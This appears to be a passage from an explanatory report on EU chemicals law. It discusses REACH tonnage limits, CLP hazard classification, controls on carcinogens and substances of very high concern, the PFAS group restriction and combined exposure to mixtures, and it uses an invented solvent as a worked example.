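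The breakdown by type weakly suggests that the difference is real. The gap is widest for mutagenic substances. If missing tests fully explained the gap, it should be narrowest there, because mutagenicity is the only CMR concern that companies must screen for even in the lowest band. But the low-tonnage figure rests on only eight substances, and a positive result in bacteria is not enough to place a substance in category 1A or 1B. The persistence data instead support the explanation that evidence is missing. Both explanations probably contribute, and only full tests on a random sample of the 5,744 substances would show how much each contributes.

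### A remedy for the known cases

The Commission recommended in 2020 that companies write a chemical safety report for every CMR substance they register at 1 to 10 tonnes. It estimated the average cost at just under €17,000 per substance and the total at about €5 million. Preventing two premature deaths or 13 cases of cancer would justify the expense.

The Commission also expected savings for the companies that use these substances. Each must already assess the risks to its own workers using the general information on a safety data sheet, which costs at least €1,500 per substance. The cost of the new reports would average €1,261 across the 3,952 users who would have to contribute information. The manufacturer or importer, which usually has more expertise than the users, would do most of the work once.

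The proposal is sensible, but it applies only to substances already on record as CMR. Companies could write the reports from the basic tests they already have, so the new duty would not uncover any carcinogens among the other 5,659 substances in the lowest band. It would add a check for PBT and vPvB properties, but only for the known CMR substances.

The UK considered the same option under its own version of REACH. *Investigation of the need for CSAs and CSRs* (2023) reports 262 CMR substances at 1 to 10 tonnes on the British database, 56 of them in that band only. It does not give the total number of substances in the band, so its figures can't be used to tell whether classification is rarer at low tonnage. Officials estimated that the additional safety reports would cost £3.7 million. Unlike the Commission, they declined to compare this with the value of avoided deaths and illness, because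 they had no data showing that the reports would prevent any. They proposed no change while the government was reconsidering registration as a whole.

Undetected hazards can only be estimated with a model. The consultancy RPA built one for the Commission and describes it in *REACH Article 138 1-10 tonnes reviews*. RPA simulated many possible cases to estimate how many hazardous substances each package of extra tests would detect, and how much disease and environmental damage this might prevent. Such a simulation requires an assumption about how many low-tonnage substances are hazardous, which nobody knows.

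To estimate costs, the Commission assumed that a first screening for PBT and vPvB substances would flag 2.7% of substances and that about a fifth of those would turn out to be PBT. Applied to the 5,744 substances registered only at 1 to 10 tonnes, these rates give about 155 suspects, of which about 31 would be PBT. The one-fifth figure comes from a 2002 study of chemicals produced in high volumes, so these estimates are rough. Although 31 is a small number, even small annual releases of such substances can add up.

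### Polymers and staying below a limit

Polymers are exempt from registration at any tonnage, and tests on their monomers do not necessarily show how the polymers behave. In 2013 the European Commission considered requiring companies to register some types of polymer, but concluded that it knew too little about the need or the feasibility to propose it (*Commission General Report on the operation of REACH*, 2018). The exemption is presumably one reason it knew so little. European law had the same circular problem with existing chemicals before REACH.

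Limits also give companies a reason to stay just below them. A company that goes from 9 to 10 tonnes of a substance a year faces a higher fee, a chemical safety report and new animal studies. It might instead turn down the last order of the year, or split its imports between two subsidiaries, whose tonnages count separately.

It is much harder to establish whether companies do this. Neither Rudén and Hansson nor Botham and colleagues examine it. ECHA publishes tonnages as bands, so outsiders cannot see whether an unusual number of companies report 9.9 tonnes. The Commission's 2013 review linked registration costs to higher prices and to markets with fewer suppliers, so companies do seem to respond to those costs in other ways. Some may plausibly limit their tonnage too, but the only evidence so far is that they have an incentive to do so.

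### Missing data above the limits

Companies that cross a tonnage limit must provide more data, but they may not do so. The first registration deadline, in November 2010, mainly concerned substances at 1,000 tonnes or more, which have the most extensive requirements. Companies submitted 27,418 complete dossiers for 5,346 substances. The Commission's 2013 review found that many of the dossiers broke the rules, some because they did not properly identify the substance. It also found that companies had done too little to assess PBT and vPvB properties. When German authorities later examined dossiers for high-tonnage substances, they also found that required data were missing.

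A dossier could count as complete even if it gave justifications in place of data. Rudén and Hansson had warned that the outcome of REACH would depend on how freely companies could use such justifications, especially in the two highest bands.

Arp and Hale's figures suggest that the problem has continued. Above 10 tonnes a company must assess persistence, yet for 773 of 3,891 structures Arp and Hale could not find enough consistent evidence to reach even a tentative view. Laboratory measurements of how long a substance lasts in water, soil or sediment were available for only 292 of all 13,405 structures. Some of these gaps are legitimate, because REACH does not normally require such measurements below 100 tonnes or for substances that break down readily.

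Botham and colleagues expect full information for 19% of substances, which is probably too optimistic. That figure is the share for which the law requires full information, and an unknown number of those dossiers fall short. Lowering the tonnage limits would not help with these shortfalls, which depend on how many dossiers ECHA checks in depth and what happens to companies whose dossiers fail.

### Cost, animals and other kinds of test

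Most companies that register CMR substances at low tonnage are large, so the usual defence of light requirements at low tonnage, that small firms could not afford more, applies to few of them. The Commission found that 766 of the 929 companies with a low-tonnage CMR registration were large and 84 were small or micro-enterprises. Many of the companies were importers or representatives of foreign manufacturers. Half of the companies would have paid €1,050 or less for all the safety reports they needed, and 95% would have paid less than €12,000.

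The argument is stronger for new tests. The Commission estimated that a study of persistence in soil costs €60,804 and a study of accumulation in fish costs €62,150. A company that sells 2 tonnes a year would have to charge about €30,000 more per tonne to recover the cost of the soil study within a year. Large firms also drop products that do not pay for themselves, and the Commission could not determine at what cost a company would withdraw a substance. If a company withdrew a harmless substance and a harmful one replaced it, the extra tests would have increased the harm.

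Animal welfare is the other main objection. Rudén and Hansson wanted the requirements that apply from 1 tonne to be similar to those for 10 tonnes once the last registration deadline had passed in 2018. Unless companies already had suitable data or qualified for waivers, this would mean at least one new animal study for each of the 5,744 substances registered only at 1 to 10 tonnes. According to Rudén and Hansson's analysis, the results would support classification for harm from repeated exposure but usually not for cancer or reproductive harm. Detecting those would take larger studies, which use many more animals and now begin at 100 or 1,000 tonnes.

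Botham and colleagues therefore propose filling the gap with non-animal methods, such as cell tests and computer models. In the higher bands, a company that wants to replace an animal study must show that the alternative is scientifically valid and good enough for classification or risk assessment, which is difficult. In the lowest band there is often no animal study to replace, so even a rough sorting into higher and lower concern would be an improvement. Regulators could first check the methods on well-studied substances and gain experience before relying on them at higher tonnages.

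They also argue against holding the new methods to an unrealistic standard. When laboratories repeated long-term animal dosing studies, effects appeared in the same organs in only 39% to 88% of cases, depending on the comparison, so a cell test that disagrees with one animal study is not necessarily wrong.

An animal study can reveal harm that nobody was looking for, whereas a cell test usually shows whether a substance affects one particular biological process. Cancer and reproductive harm can arise through many processes, so a regulator would need a large set of tests and a way to combine the results. Botham and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the risk that over-cautious methods could lead to restrictions on harmless substances. Several of them work for chemical or consumer goods companies (Syngenta, BASF, Dow and Unilever), which would bear some of the cost of such restrictions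 but would also benefit if cheaper tests replaced animal studies. When they wrote, the Commission was considering changing the standard tests as part of a revision of REACH that it has since abandoned.

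## How hazard classification triggers controls at any tonnage

A company that makes 500 kilograms of a solvent a year does not have to register it under REACH. But if somebody has already shown that the solvent causes cancer in animals, the company must act on that evidence however little it makes. The duty comes from a separate law on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP), the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008* (2008). REACH adds further controls for the most dangerous substances, and few of these have a minimum tonnage either.

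### Classifying a substance

Under CLP, a company must classify a substance or mixture before selling it. A hazard class is a kind of danger, such as flammability, skin corrosion or cancer. Most classes are divided into categories by severity, although the cancer categories are based on strength of evidence.

The company gathers existing evidence, including laboratory tests, accident reports and new scientific findings, and compares it with the criteria for each hazard class. CLP requires new tests only for physical hazards, such as explosiveness, and only if the company lacks adequate data. For health and environmental hazards, the company may rely on existing evidence, much of which comes from tests that REACH requires at certain tonnages.

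If a substance meets the criteria for a hazard class, its label must carry the standard warnings for that class. These usually include a symbol, the word "Danger" or "Warning", a sentence describing the hazard, and advice on precautions. CLP does not apply to finished medicines, cosmetics and foods, or to research substances that are kept off the market and used under controlled conditions.

The company must also notify ECHA of the classification within a month of first putting the substance on the market. *Classification and Labelling Notification*, a guide from the Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, explains that the duty applies to hazardous substances in any quantity. Companies need to notify ECHA of non-hazardous substances only if REACH requires registration. According to the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, the duty also covers hazardous polymers,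 which are exempt from registration.

If a company classifies a substance in some hazard classes but not others, it must tell ECHA for each of the others whether it lacked data, had inconclusive data, or had good data that did not justify classification. ECHA can therefore distinguish an untested substance from one that passed its tests, but customers cannot do so from the label.

### The criteria for cancer

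ReachOnline's *Classification criteria for substances* reproduces the CLP criteria for carcinogens. Category 1A covers substances known to cause cancer in people, based mostly on human studies. Category 1B covers substances presumed to cause cancer in people, based mostly on animal studies. Category 2 covers suspected carcinogens, where the evidence is weaker.

Animal evidence is normally sufficient for category 1B if the substance causes malignant tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. One well-conducted study can be enough if tumours increase in both sexes, or if they are unusually common or appear unusually early. Evidence counts as "limited" if it comes from a single experiment, there are doubts about how the researchers ran the study, or all the tumours are benign. Limited animal evidence usually leads to category 2.

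Suppose a university laboratory finds malignant liver tumours in male rats dosed with melorane, the invented solvent. The company would probably have to classify it as a category 2 carcinogen. If another laboratory then found such tumours in mice, melorane would belong in category 1B, even if the company sold only 500 kilograms a year.

Assessors also consider whether the doses were so high that general poisoning caused the tumours, and whether the biological process behind them also occurs in humans. They generally need more complete information to lower concern than to raise it. They can classify a substance that nobody has tested for cancer if a chemical with a similar structure causes tumours and other evidence supports the comparison, such as evidence that the body converts both into the same products.

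The categories do not rank carcinogens by potency. CNRS (2025), the French national research organisation, notes that a carcinogen's classification does not indicate the level of cancer risk from using it.

According to ReachOnline's *Classification criteria for mixtures*, a mixture counts as a carcinogen if it contains at least 0.1% of a category 1A or 1B carcinogen, or at least 1% of a category 2 carcinogen. These limits apply to concentration, whatever the total amount. A one-kilogram bottle containing 0.2% of a category 1B carcinogen needs a cancer warning even though it holds only 2 grams of the substance, while a 20-tonne tanker load containing 0.05% holds 10 kilograms and doesn't need one.

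### Company classifications and harmonised ones

In most cases, companies classify their own substances, and two companies can classify the same substance differently. CLP requires them to make every effort to agree but sets no deadline.

The EU usually sets a harmonised classification, which binds every company, for the most serious hazards. CMR substances and those that cause breathing allergies normally receive one. A national authority can propose a classification to ECHA, as can a company if the official list has no entry for that hazard. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment has 18 months to give an opinion, and the European Commission then decides whether to add the substance to the list in Annex VI of CLP, which has more than 4,000 entries.

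The Norwegian Environment Agency's *Høring* (2026) describes proposals open for comment in November 2026, including one for 6PPD, a tyre additive, and one for an extract of grapevine wood.

Companies cannot override a substance's harmonised classification, but they must still classify the substance for any hazards it does not cover. A company with new evidence that the harmonised classification is wrong must submit that evidence to a national authority.

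### What a CMR classification sets off

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2004/37/EC* (2004) protects workers from carcinogenic, mutagenic and reprotoxic (CMR) substances in categories 1A and 1B. It covers any substance that meets the criteria for these categories, so employers cannot wait for a harmonised classification before protecting workers.

An employer first assesses how much of the substance workers are exposed to and for how long. The employer must then replace the substance with something less dangerous if that is technically possible. Otherwise the employer must use it in a closed system or, if that is also impossible, reduce exposure as far as technically possible. The directive makes no allowance for cost at any of these steps. The last step is less strict for substances that harm reproduction only above a known safe level.

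Employers must also keep exposure below legal limits where these exist, train staff, and restrict access to risk areas. If the assessment reveals a risk to health, they must keep a list of the workers concerned for at least 40 years after exposure ends, or five years for substances toxic to reproduction. Classification brings the employer under the directive at any tonnage, but the employer's duties depend partly on exposure.

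Entries 28 to 30 of REACH Annex XVII also ban companies from supplying the general public with category 1A or 1B CMR substances, either on their own or in mixtures above a concentration limit. The usual limit is 0.1% for carcinogens and mutagens and 0.3% for substances toxic to reproduction. The ban exempts motor fuels and artists' paints, as well as medicines and cosmetics, which have their own laws.

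The ban applies only after the EU has adopted a harmonised classification and the Commission has added the substance to an appendix of REACH. If melorane's maker placed it in category 1B, the workplace duties would apply immediately, but shops could legally keep selling it until the EU had completed both steps.

### Substances of very high concern

REACH also has controls for substances of very high concern. MSDS-Europe's *Candidate List* summarises the grounds in Article 57. A substance qualifies if it is carcinogenic, mutagenic or toxic for reproduction (CMR) in category 1A or 1B, if it is persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT), if it is very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB), or if authorities decide case by case that it causes an equivalent level of concern.

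Under Article 59, a national authority, or ECHA at the Commission's request, prepares a dossier arguing that the substance qualifies. Other authorities and the public can comment. If nobody does, ECHA adds the substance to the candidate list of substances that may face stricter control. If there are comments, a committee of national representatives must agree unanimously to list it. If the committee cannot agree, the Commission decides.

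ECHA's list had 253 entries in February 2026, some covering whole groups of chemicals, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to list of substances* (2026). The latest additions were bisphenol AF, which is toxic for reproduction, and the solvent n-hexane. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *PRIO has been updated with information about new substances* (2026) states that n-hexane qualified on the ground of equivalent concern.

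A CMR classification makes a substance eligible for the candidate list, but the substance joins the list only if an authority proposes it. For 2019, the Commission counted 294 CMR substances in categories 1A and 1B registered at 1 to 10 tonnes, which is more than the number of entries on the candidate list. The two figures are not strictly comparable because some entries cover groups of substances, but many known CMR substances are probably not on the list.

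Listing creates legal duties straight away, as Jackson (2025) notes in *ECHA Adds Three Hazardous Chemicals to Candidate List*. Under Article 33 of REACH, a company that supplies an article (a finished object such as a toy or a cable) containing more than 0.1% of a listed substance by weight must give business customers, and any consumers who ask, enough information to use it safely. Under Article 7(2), EU producers and importers of such articles must notify ECHA within six months of the listing, but only if the articles contain more than one tonne of the substance a year in total.

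In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 0.1% limit applies to each component that was an article in its own right. A 100-gram bicycle grip containing 1 gram of a listed substance is 1% that substance by weight, but the same gram is less than 0.01% of a 15-kilogram bicycle. Under the ruling, a company cannot avoid the duty by fitting the grip to something heavy.

Companies can still use substances on the candidate list. *How long will substances of very high concern still be allowed* (2026), by CHEM Trust, a group that campaigns against harmful chemicals, reports that 23 of these substances remain legal in plastics that touch food. The European Food Safety Authority concluded that only the permission for melamine needed a review.

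### Authorisation

The Commission can move a substance from the candidate list to the authorisation list in REACH Annex XIV after ECHA recommends it. High volume is one of the reasons ECHA gives a substance priority. Each entry has a "sunset date", after which companies may not use the substance, or sell it for use, without permission. An April 2022 amendment brought the list to 59 entries.

A company applying for permission for a particular use must include a chemical safety report and an analysis of alternatives. The Commission grants permission if the company shows that it adequately controls the risk. For PBT and vPvB substances, and for CMR substances with no known safe level, the company must instead show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. Every permission has a review date.

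Authorisation has no minimum tonnage, so a workshop that uses 5 kilograms a year needs permission just as a large factory does. However, REACH exempts isolated intermediates and uses in medicines and food. Authorisation also does not cover imported articles. A European factory may need permission to make a part with a substance, while a competitor can make the same part with it abroad and import the part freely, unless another rule forbids this.

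### Restriction

Authorities can close that gap with a restriction, which bans or limits the manufacture, sale or use of a substance throughout the EU and can cover imported articles. The substance does not need to be on the candidate list first. Under the ordinary procedure, a national authority or ECHA must show an unacceptable risk, which requires considering exposure as well as hazard.

A French proposal to restrict octocrylene, a sunscreen ingredient that is very toxic to aquatic life, shows the steps in the restriction process. France submitted it in July 2025, and a six-month public consultation ended in March 2026, according to the Norwegian Environment Agency's *Oktokrilen* (2026). ECHA's committees for risk assessment and for socio-economic analysis then supported it. By November the proposal had reached the Commission, which could put forward a restriction for national representatives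 to consider and the Parliament and Council to scrutinise.

Larger proposals take longer. Five countries proposed a restriction on PFAS, the persistent "forever chemicals", in January 2023. ECHA backed a wide-ranging restriction only in November 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *EU-Behörde schlägt neue Regeln für Ewigkeitschemikalien vor* (2026).

Article 68(2) of REACH lets the Commission propose restrictions on consumer use of CMR substances in categories 1A and 1B without a full dossier or opinions from ECHA's committees. Hazard classification and likely consumer use take the place of a detailed risk assessment. The Commission uses this shorter procedure to add substances to the ban on sales to the public, and it can also extend controls to articles, which that ban does not cover. In 2018 it used the procedure to limit 33 CMR substances in clothing, other textiles and shoes, though this still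 took about three years from the first consultation.

The numbered entries in REACH Annex XVII reached 78 in 2023, when the Commission added microplastics. An entry can cover anywhere from one substance to hundreds. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) reports that the Commission had adopted 11 restrictions since 2022 and six more were in the final stages.

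### Where amounts still matter

Hazard triggers most of these duties, but nearly all of them also depend on concentration, and one depends on tonnage.

| Duty | Trigger | Minimum tonnage | Usual minimum concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label with a cancer warning | Category 1A or 1B carcinogen | None | 0.1% |
| Workplace controls | CMR, category 1A or 1B | None | 0.1%; 0.3% if toxic for reproduction |
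| Ban on sale to the public | Harmonised CMR classification, category 1A or 1B | None | 0.1%; 0.3% if toxic for reproduction |
| Safety information about articles | Candidate list | None | 0.1% of the article |
| Notification to ECHA about articles | Candidate list | More than 1 tonne a year per company | 0.1% of the article |
| Authorisation | Authorisation list | None | 0.1%; 0.3% if toxic for reproduction |

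If a company imports 900,000 of the bicycle grips a year, they contain 0.9 tonnes of the listed substance. The company must give its customers safety information but does not have to notify ECHA. At 1.1 million grips, it must do both. Tonnage here affects only the duty to notify ECHA, so the people who handle the grips have the same right to information in both cases.

### The hazard classes added in 2023

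Before 2023, CLP had no hazard classes for several dangers that authorities were already dealing with under REACH. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/707* added classes for endocrine disruptors, which interfere with hormones, and for substances that persist in the environment.

Endocrine disruptors have one class for human health and another for the environment. Category 1 for human health requires evidence that the substance affects the hormone system, evidence of harm in a whole organism or its offspring, and a biologically plausible link between the two. If the evidence is less convincing, the substance goes in category 2.

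The two classes for persistent substances rely on numerical limits. One covers PBT and vPvB substances. The other covers persistent, mobile and toxic (PMT) and very persistent, very mobile (vPvM) substances, which can travel through soil into drinking water and are hard to remove. The table shows the main limits.

| Property | Ordinary limit | Limit for "very" |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent: half-life in fresh water | More than 40 days | More than 60 days |
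| Persistent: half-life in soil | More than 120 days | More than 180 days |
| Bioaccumulative: concentration in aquatic life relative to water | More than 2,000 times | More than 5,000 times |
| Mobile: log Koc | Below 3 | Below 2 |
| Toxic: long-term no-effect concentration for aquatic life | Below 0.01 mg per litre | Not needed |

Koc measures how strongly a substance binds to organic matter in soil. At a log Koc of 3, a kilogram of organic carbon holds as much of the substance as 1,000 litres of water, and at lower values more of it stays in the water. A substance can also count as toxic because of other classifications, such as carcinogenic, mutagenic or toxic for reproduction (CMR).

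Suppose melorane had a half-life of 50 days in rivers and 100 days in soil, and a log Koc of 1.5. It would be persistent, though not very persistent, and very mobile, so it would belong in the new class only if it were also toxic. If the company sold less than 100 tonnes a year, it might never have to measure those half-lives.

The new criteria have applied since 1 May 2025 to substances new to the market and since 1 November 2026 to all others. New mixtures have had to comply since 1 May 2026, and older ones have until 1 May 2028. Labels carry warnings such as "Accumulates in the environment and living organisms including in humans", but will have no symbol until countries agree on one at the United Nations.

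The Commission copied the criteria for PBT and vPvB substances from REACH Annex XIII into CLP, which extended the duty to classify and label such substances to companies below the one-tonne registration limit. According to the Norwegian Environment Agency's *Oppdatering av CLP-forordningen* (2026), the Commission was consulting until 24 November 2026 on moving endocrine disruptors, PBT and vPvB substances already identified under other laws into CLP's harmonised list. The new classes still have weaker consequences than a CMR classification because they do not trigger the ban on sales to the public or the shorter route to restriction.

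### The 2026 simplification deal

In June 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and Council reached a political agreement on a package to simplify the rules on cosmetics, fertilisers and chemical labels. The main points in the European Parliament's *Chemicals* (2026) concern the consequences of classification and do not change the hazard criteria. Labels must remain legible for consumers, and cosmetics containing CMR substances must leave the market sooner than the Commission had proposed.

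A separate Commission proposal would change the criteria themselves to bring CLP into line with recent revisions of the United Nations classification system. Moseley (2026) writes in *EU CLP Update* that the proposal provides for non-animal methods in classifying some health hazards, including skin corrosion and irritation. The Commission planned to adopt it in the last quarter of 2026.

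## What hazard classification misses

A CMR classification brings controls on a substance however little of it is made, but classification can take a long time. Somebody has to suspect the hazard, run the tests and take a proposal through the EU's procedures, and companies can usually keep selling the substance in the meantime. The process also deals mostly with one substance at a time, so manufacturers can respond to a ban by switching to a closely related one, and the combined effects of the many substances people take in can be missed.

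### From first suspicion to restriction

Most substances suspected of being hazardous still lack the data needed to confirm it. According to ECHA's *Speeding up the identification of chemicals of concern* (2023), the agency assessed around 5,000 of the more than 12,000 registered substances between 2019 and 2022. It saw no need for further EU controls on about 60% of them, because hazard or exposure seemed low or existing controls seemed sufficient. Nearly 30% might eventually need controls, but for the vast majority of these the suspected hazard would first have to be confirmed with new data. ECHA needed more data on the other 10% before it could say what the hazard might be, and in some of these cases it could not demand the data under REACH because the tonnage was too low.

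In 2022 ECHA flagged nearly 500 substances for possible controls. It had enough evidence to consider acting on nearly 200 of them, mainly through harmonised classification, but it could not go further with the other 300 until it had new data.

The later stages are slow too. Suppose a laboratory confirms that melorane, the invented solvent, is a category 1B carcinogen. ECHA's committee may take 18 months to give its opinion on the harmonised classification, and the Commission's shorter restriction procedure took about three years for the 33 CMR substances in clothing. At that pace, restricting melorane in consumer articles would take at least four and a half years, not counting the tests or the time the Commission took to act on the committee's opinion.

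The full restriction procedure for PFAS (persistent "forever chemicals") takes five years on average, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026). The auditors also found that assessing the hazards of a PFAS can take many years and sometimes produces no clear answer.

Some of the delay is unrelated to evidence. Once ECHA's committees have finished, the Commission has three months to draft a restriction. Two campaign groups reviewed the 22 files on the Commission's 2022 roadmap of planned restrictions, and the European Environmental Bureau's *Europe's bold chemical safety drive is on ice* (2026) summarises the results. A third had made no progress. For another third, the Commission had missed the three-month deadline, taking two years on average and nearly four in the worst case.

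These groups want faster restrictions, but an official investigation of a related procedure, authorisation, also found delays. EcoPolitic's *European Commission was criticized for its slowness in withdrawing dangerous substances* reports that Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, concluded that the Commission took more than 14 months on average over authorisation decisions that it should have drafted within three. A company that applied in time can keep using the substance while it waits. The Commission's count of 11 restrictions adopted since 2022 sounds more favourable, but it is compatible with the evidence of delay because a restriction adopted two years late still counts towards the total.

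The campaigners also calculate that the Commission's delays on just six files led to at least 98,355 tonnes of chemical pollution. That figure is less exact than it looks, because it depends on how much pollution timely restrictions would have prevented and adds together substances that may differ greatly in hazard. Their example of lead in ammunition is more persuasive. The European Environmental Bureau's *Four years later* (2026) argues that the science and the legal basis already exist and that the delay is in implementation. Further testing would not speed up a case like that.

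Even after a restriction takes effect, authorities may not check whether companies obey it. In the auditors' survey, a third of the 27 member states had made no targeted checks on PFAS under chemical law between 2020 and 2025.

### When companies classify the same substance differently

Companies' own classifications can take effect much sooner, because a company must act on new evidence without waiting for the EU. But two companies may reach different conclusions. Suppose one maker of melorane knows about tumours in both rats and mice and classifies the substance in category 1B, while another knows only about the rats and chooses category 2. A cleaning product containing 0.5% melorane needs a cancer warning under the first company's classification but not under the second's, because the concentration limit for category 2 is ten times higher.

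The second company's customers may never learn of the discrepancy, so employers who trust the milder label may unknowingly break the rules on carcinogens at work. The company gains from the error because its product looks safer than its rival's and seems to bring fewer duties.

ECHA's public inventory lists the classifications that companies notify. The number of conflicting entries would be only a rough guide to the number of mistakes. Two companies can classify the same substance differently and both be right. For example, melorane from one factory may contain a carcinogenic impurity that another factory removes, in which case the two products should have different labels. Matching entries can also be wrong, since a small importer may simply copy the most common one.

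A harmonised classification binds every supplier, but the official procedure for adopting one is slow. ECHA reports that national authorities increasingly propose such classifications for groups of similar substances, which should at least reduce the effort per substance.

### From PFOS and PFOA to their replacements

PFAS show what can happen when regulators control one substance at a time. They are a family of synthetic chemicals with carbon–fluorine bonds, which are among the strongest in organic chemistry. PFAS repel water and grease and withstand heat, so manufacturers use them in raincoats, non-stick pans, firefighting foam and semiconductor production. Their carbon–fluorine bonds also keep them from breaking down in the environment.

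Regulators began with PFOS and PFOA, the two PFAS that companies had made in the largest amounts. Governments now ban or restrict both worldwide. But according to Halleux's (2026) briefing for the European Parliament, *Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances*, companies have generally replaced regulated PFAS with other PFAS. PFBS replaced PFOS, and HFPO-DA, better known as GenX, replaced PFOA in making fluoropolymers, the plastics used in non-stick coatings. Authorities have since identified both replacements as substances of very high concern.

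| PFAS | Connection | EU position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PFOS and PFOA | The most widely produced early PFAS | Ban on manufacture, sale and use |
| PFBS | Replacement for PFOS | Candidate list |
| HFPO-DA (GenX) | Replacement for PFOA in fluoropolymer production | Candidate list |
| Acids with 9 to 14 carbon atoms | Longer relatives of PFOA, which has 8 | Restriction under REACH |
| PFHxA | Shorter relative of PFOA, with 6 carbon atoms | Restriction under REACH |
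| TFA | Breakdown product of many PFAS | New classification awaiting a Commission decision |

A replacement can fall outside a ban without being any safer than the banned substance, and a difference of one carbon atom can be enough. Authorities restricted PFOA's longer relatives in steps, first those with chains of 9 to 14 carbon atoms and then those with chains of up to 21. Countries agreed the second step in May 2025 under the Stockholm Convention, the treaty on persistent pollutants, and a 2026 regulation added it to EU law, according to Générations Futures' *PFAS : les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21)* (2026).

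Classification can even encourage manufacturers to replace a classified chemical with a less-studied one that may be no safer. Data on health effects exist for fewer than 50 PFAS, so a manufacturer looking for an alternative to PFOA could choose among hundreds of related chemicals with no cancer warning. Most of them had not been studied well enough to justify one. The auditors conclude that the principle of "no data, no market" has largely remained theoretical for PFAS.

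Some hazards also appear only after a product has broken down. Several PFAS used as pesticides, medicines and refrigerants turn into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which dissolves easily in water and is very hard to remove from it. In June 2026 ECHA's risk committee recommended classifying TFA as toxic for reproduction in category 1B and as very persistent and very mobile. A label based only on a parent chemical's toxicity would not cover these hazards.

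### Restricting the whole group

About 1,400 of the roughly 10,000 known PFAS are in use. If authorities restricted those 1,400 individually, with each procedure taking five years and 50 running at once, they would need 140 years. This calculation is illustrative, and it assumes ten restrictions a year, well above the Commission's recent pace.

Authorities in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden therefore proposed a restriction based on a chemical structure that all PFAS share. It covers more than 10,000 substances, including polymers and PFAS that nobody yet sells. All of them are very persistent or break down into substances that are. Many also raise other concerns, such as toxicity, but the proposal does not depend on proving that each one is toxic. Companies would no longer be able to avoid restrictions by switching from one PFAS to another.

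The proposal would ban manufacture, sale and use above set concentrations after 18 months. Uses with alternatives under development would get a further 5 years, and those with no known alternative a further 12. Active ingredients in pesticides, disinfectants and medicines would be exempt because other laws cover them, although ECHA's risk committee thinks those laws do not fully deal with persistent emissions.

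ECHA's socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on the proposed universal PFAS restriction on 19 November 2026. In their March opinions, both ECHA committees had recommended removing or sharply reducing many of the proposed exemptions, according to Covington's *ECHA launches a new public consultation on a proposed universal ban* (2026). Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*, a consultancy's summary, dates the formal start of the process to July 2021, and the five authorities had by then been gathering evidence for more than a year.

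Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date for the legislation. That is probably when the Commission will present its draft, since 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population must then approve it, and the Parliament and Council usually have up to three months to object. An 18-month transition follows, so even the general ban is very unlikely to apply before 2029.

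The Commission may also choose a narrower restriction than the one the five authorities proposed. In 2020 it promised to end all non-essential uses. By July 2025 it was discussing a ban in consumer products such as cosmetics and outdoor clothing, while allowing industrial use to continue in critical sectors where no adequate alternative exists. Germany's government now appears to oppose a ban on the whole group, according to a summary of its chemicals strategy on LexBlog, although German authorities helped write the proposal.

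Working on the whole group has also had a drawback. The auditors found that no new EU procedure to restrict particular PFAS has begun in the years since the group proposal appeared, although narrower measures might have taken effect sooner. Some countries have acted alone, including France, which banned PFAS in cosmetics, clothing, shoes and ski wax from January 2026.

### Exposure to many substances at once

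A group restriction helps with chemically related substances, but unrelated ones can also do harm together. CLP covers mixtures that companies make on purpose, such as paint, but not the combinations that form when residues of paint, pesticides and medicines mix in a river or in somebody's body.

A policy paper in *Science* by a team of European scientists proposes a "mixture allocation factor" to deal with combined exposure to several chemicals (European Commission, *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures*, 2026). The scientists borrow the idea of a "risk cup" from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which devised it for pesticides. The cup represents the total exposure a person can safely take. Several chemicals can together exceed that total even when each stays within its own limit.

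In a chemical safety report, a company only has to show that the ratio of exposure to no-effect level is below 1 for its own substance. Suppose melorane and four other solvents, each from a different company, all damage the liver, and a worker takes in each at 0.4 of its no-effect level. Each company can report that its risk is under control, but if the effects add together, the combined ratio is 2.

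A factor of 5 would require each company to keep its ratio below 0.2, so that the five ratios added up to less than 1. This approach is attractive because nobody has to work out which of the countless possible combinations occur. The 5 is only an illustration, and any single figure would be too low for some people and too high for others. A worker exposed to ten such solvents at 0.19 each would still have a total of 1.9, while a worker who handled only melorane would gain a margin that the mixture argument does not justify.

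A mixture factor applied in chemical safety reports would not cover substances below 10 tonnes. According to the European Environmental Bureau's *Too little, too late*, the Commission discussed an even narrower version, which the industry association Cefic wanted, that would apply only to high-volume substances. This would spare companies with small sales, but combined exposure to many low-volume substances can reach unsafe levels just as exposure to a few high-volume ones can. Neither version looks likely soon, since the Commission has abandoned its planned revision of REACH.

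### The case for judging risk instead

Companies make the opposite complaint, that hazard triggers cover too many uses. A small workshop needs authorisation even if it keeps the substance in sealed equipment and no worker breathes it in. A ban can also remove a useful product without protecting anyone, or push manufacturers towards an alternative that nobody has studied. The history of PFOS and PFOA gives some support to this last argument.

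*Economic Analysis of the Impacts of the Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability* (Johansen, Louro and colleagues, 2021), a consultancy report for Cefic, distinguishes two approaches to regulation. Under a generic approach, a hazardous property automatically triggers a fixed measure, such as a ban, based on general assumptions about exposure. Under a specific approach, assessors first study how people and the environment are exposed to the substance in each use, and then choose measures based on what they find.

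The generic approach therefore partly accounts for exposure, but in advance and for whole categories of use. The ban on selling CMR substances to the public, for instance, makes sense if regulators assume that households will not reliably wear gloves or ventilate a room. Authorities also consider exposure when they decide which substances to pursue. Low exposure was one of the reasons ECHA gave for taking no further action on 60% of the substances it screened.

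Johansen and colleagues surveyed members of Cefic and its partner associations about the costs of extending the generic approach. They left out benefits to health and the environment because they expected the Commission to assess those. Their survey can therefore indicate what wider hazard triggers would cost companies, but not whether the benefits would justify those costs.

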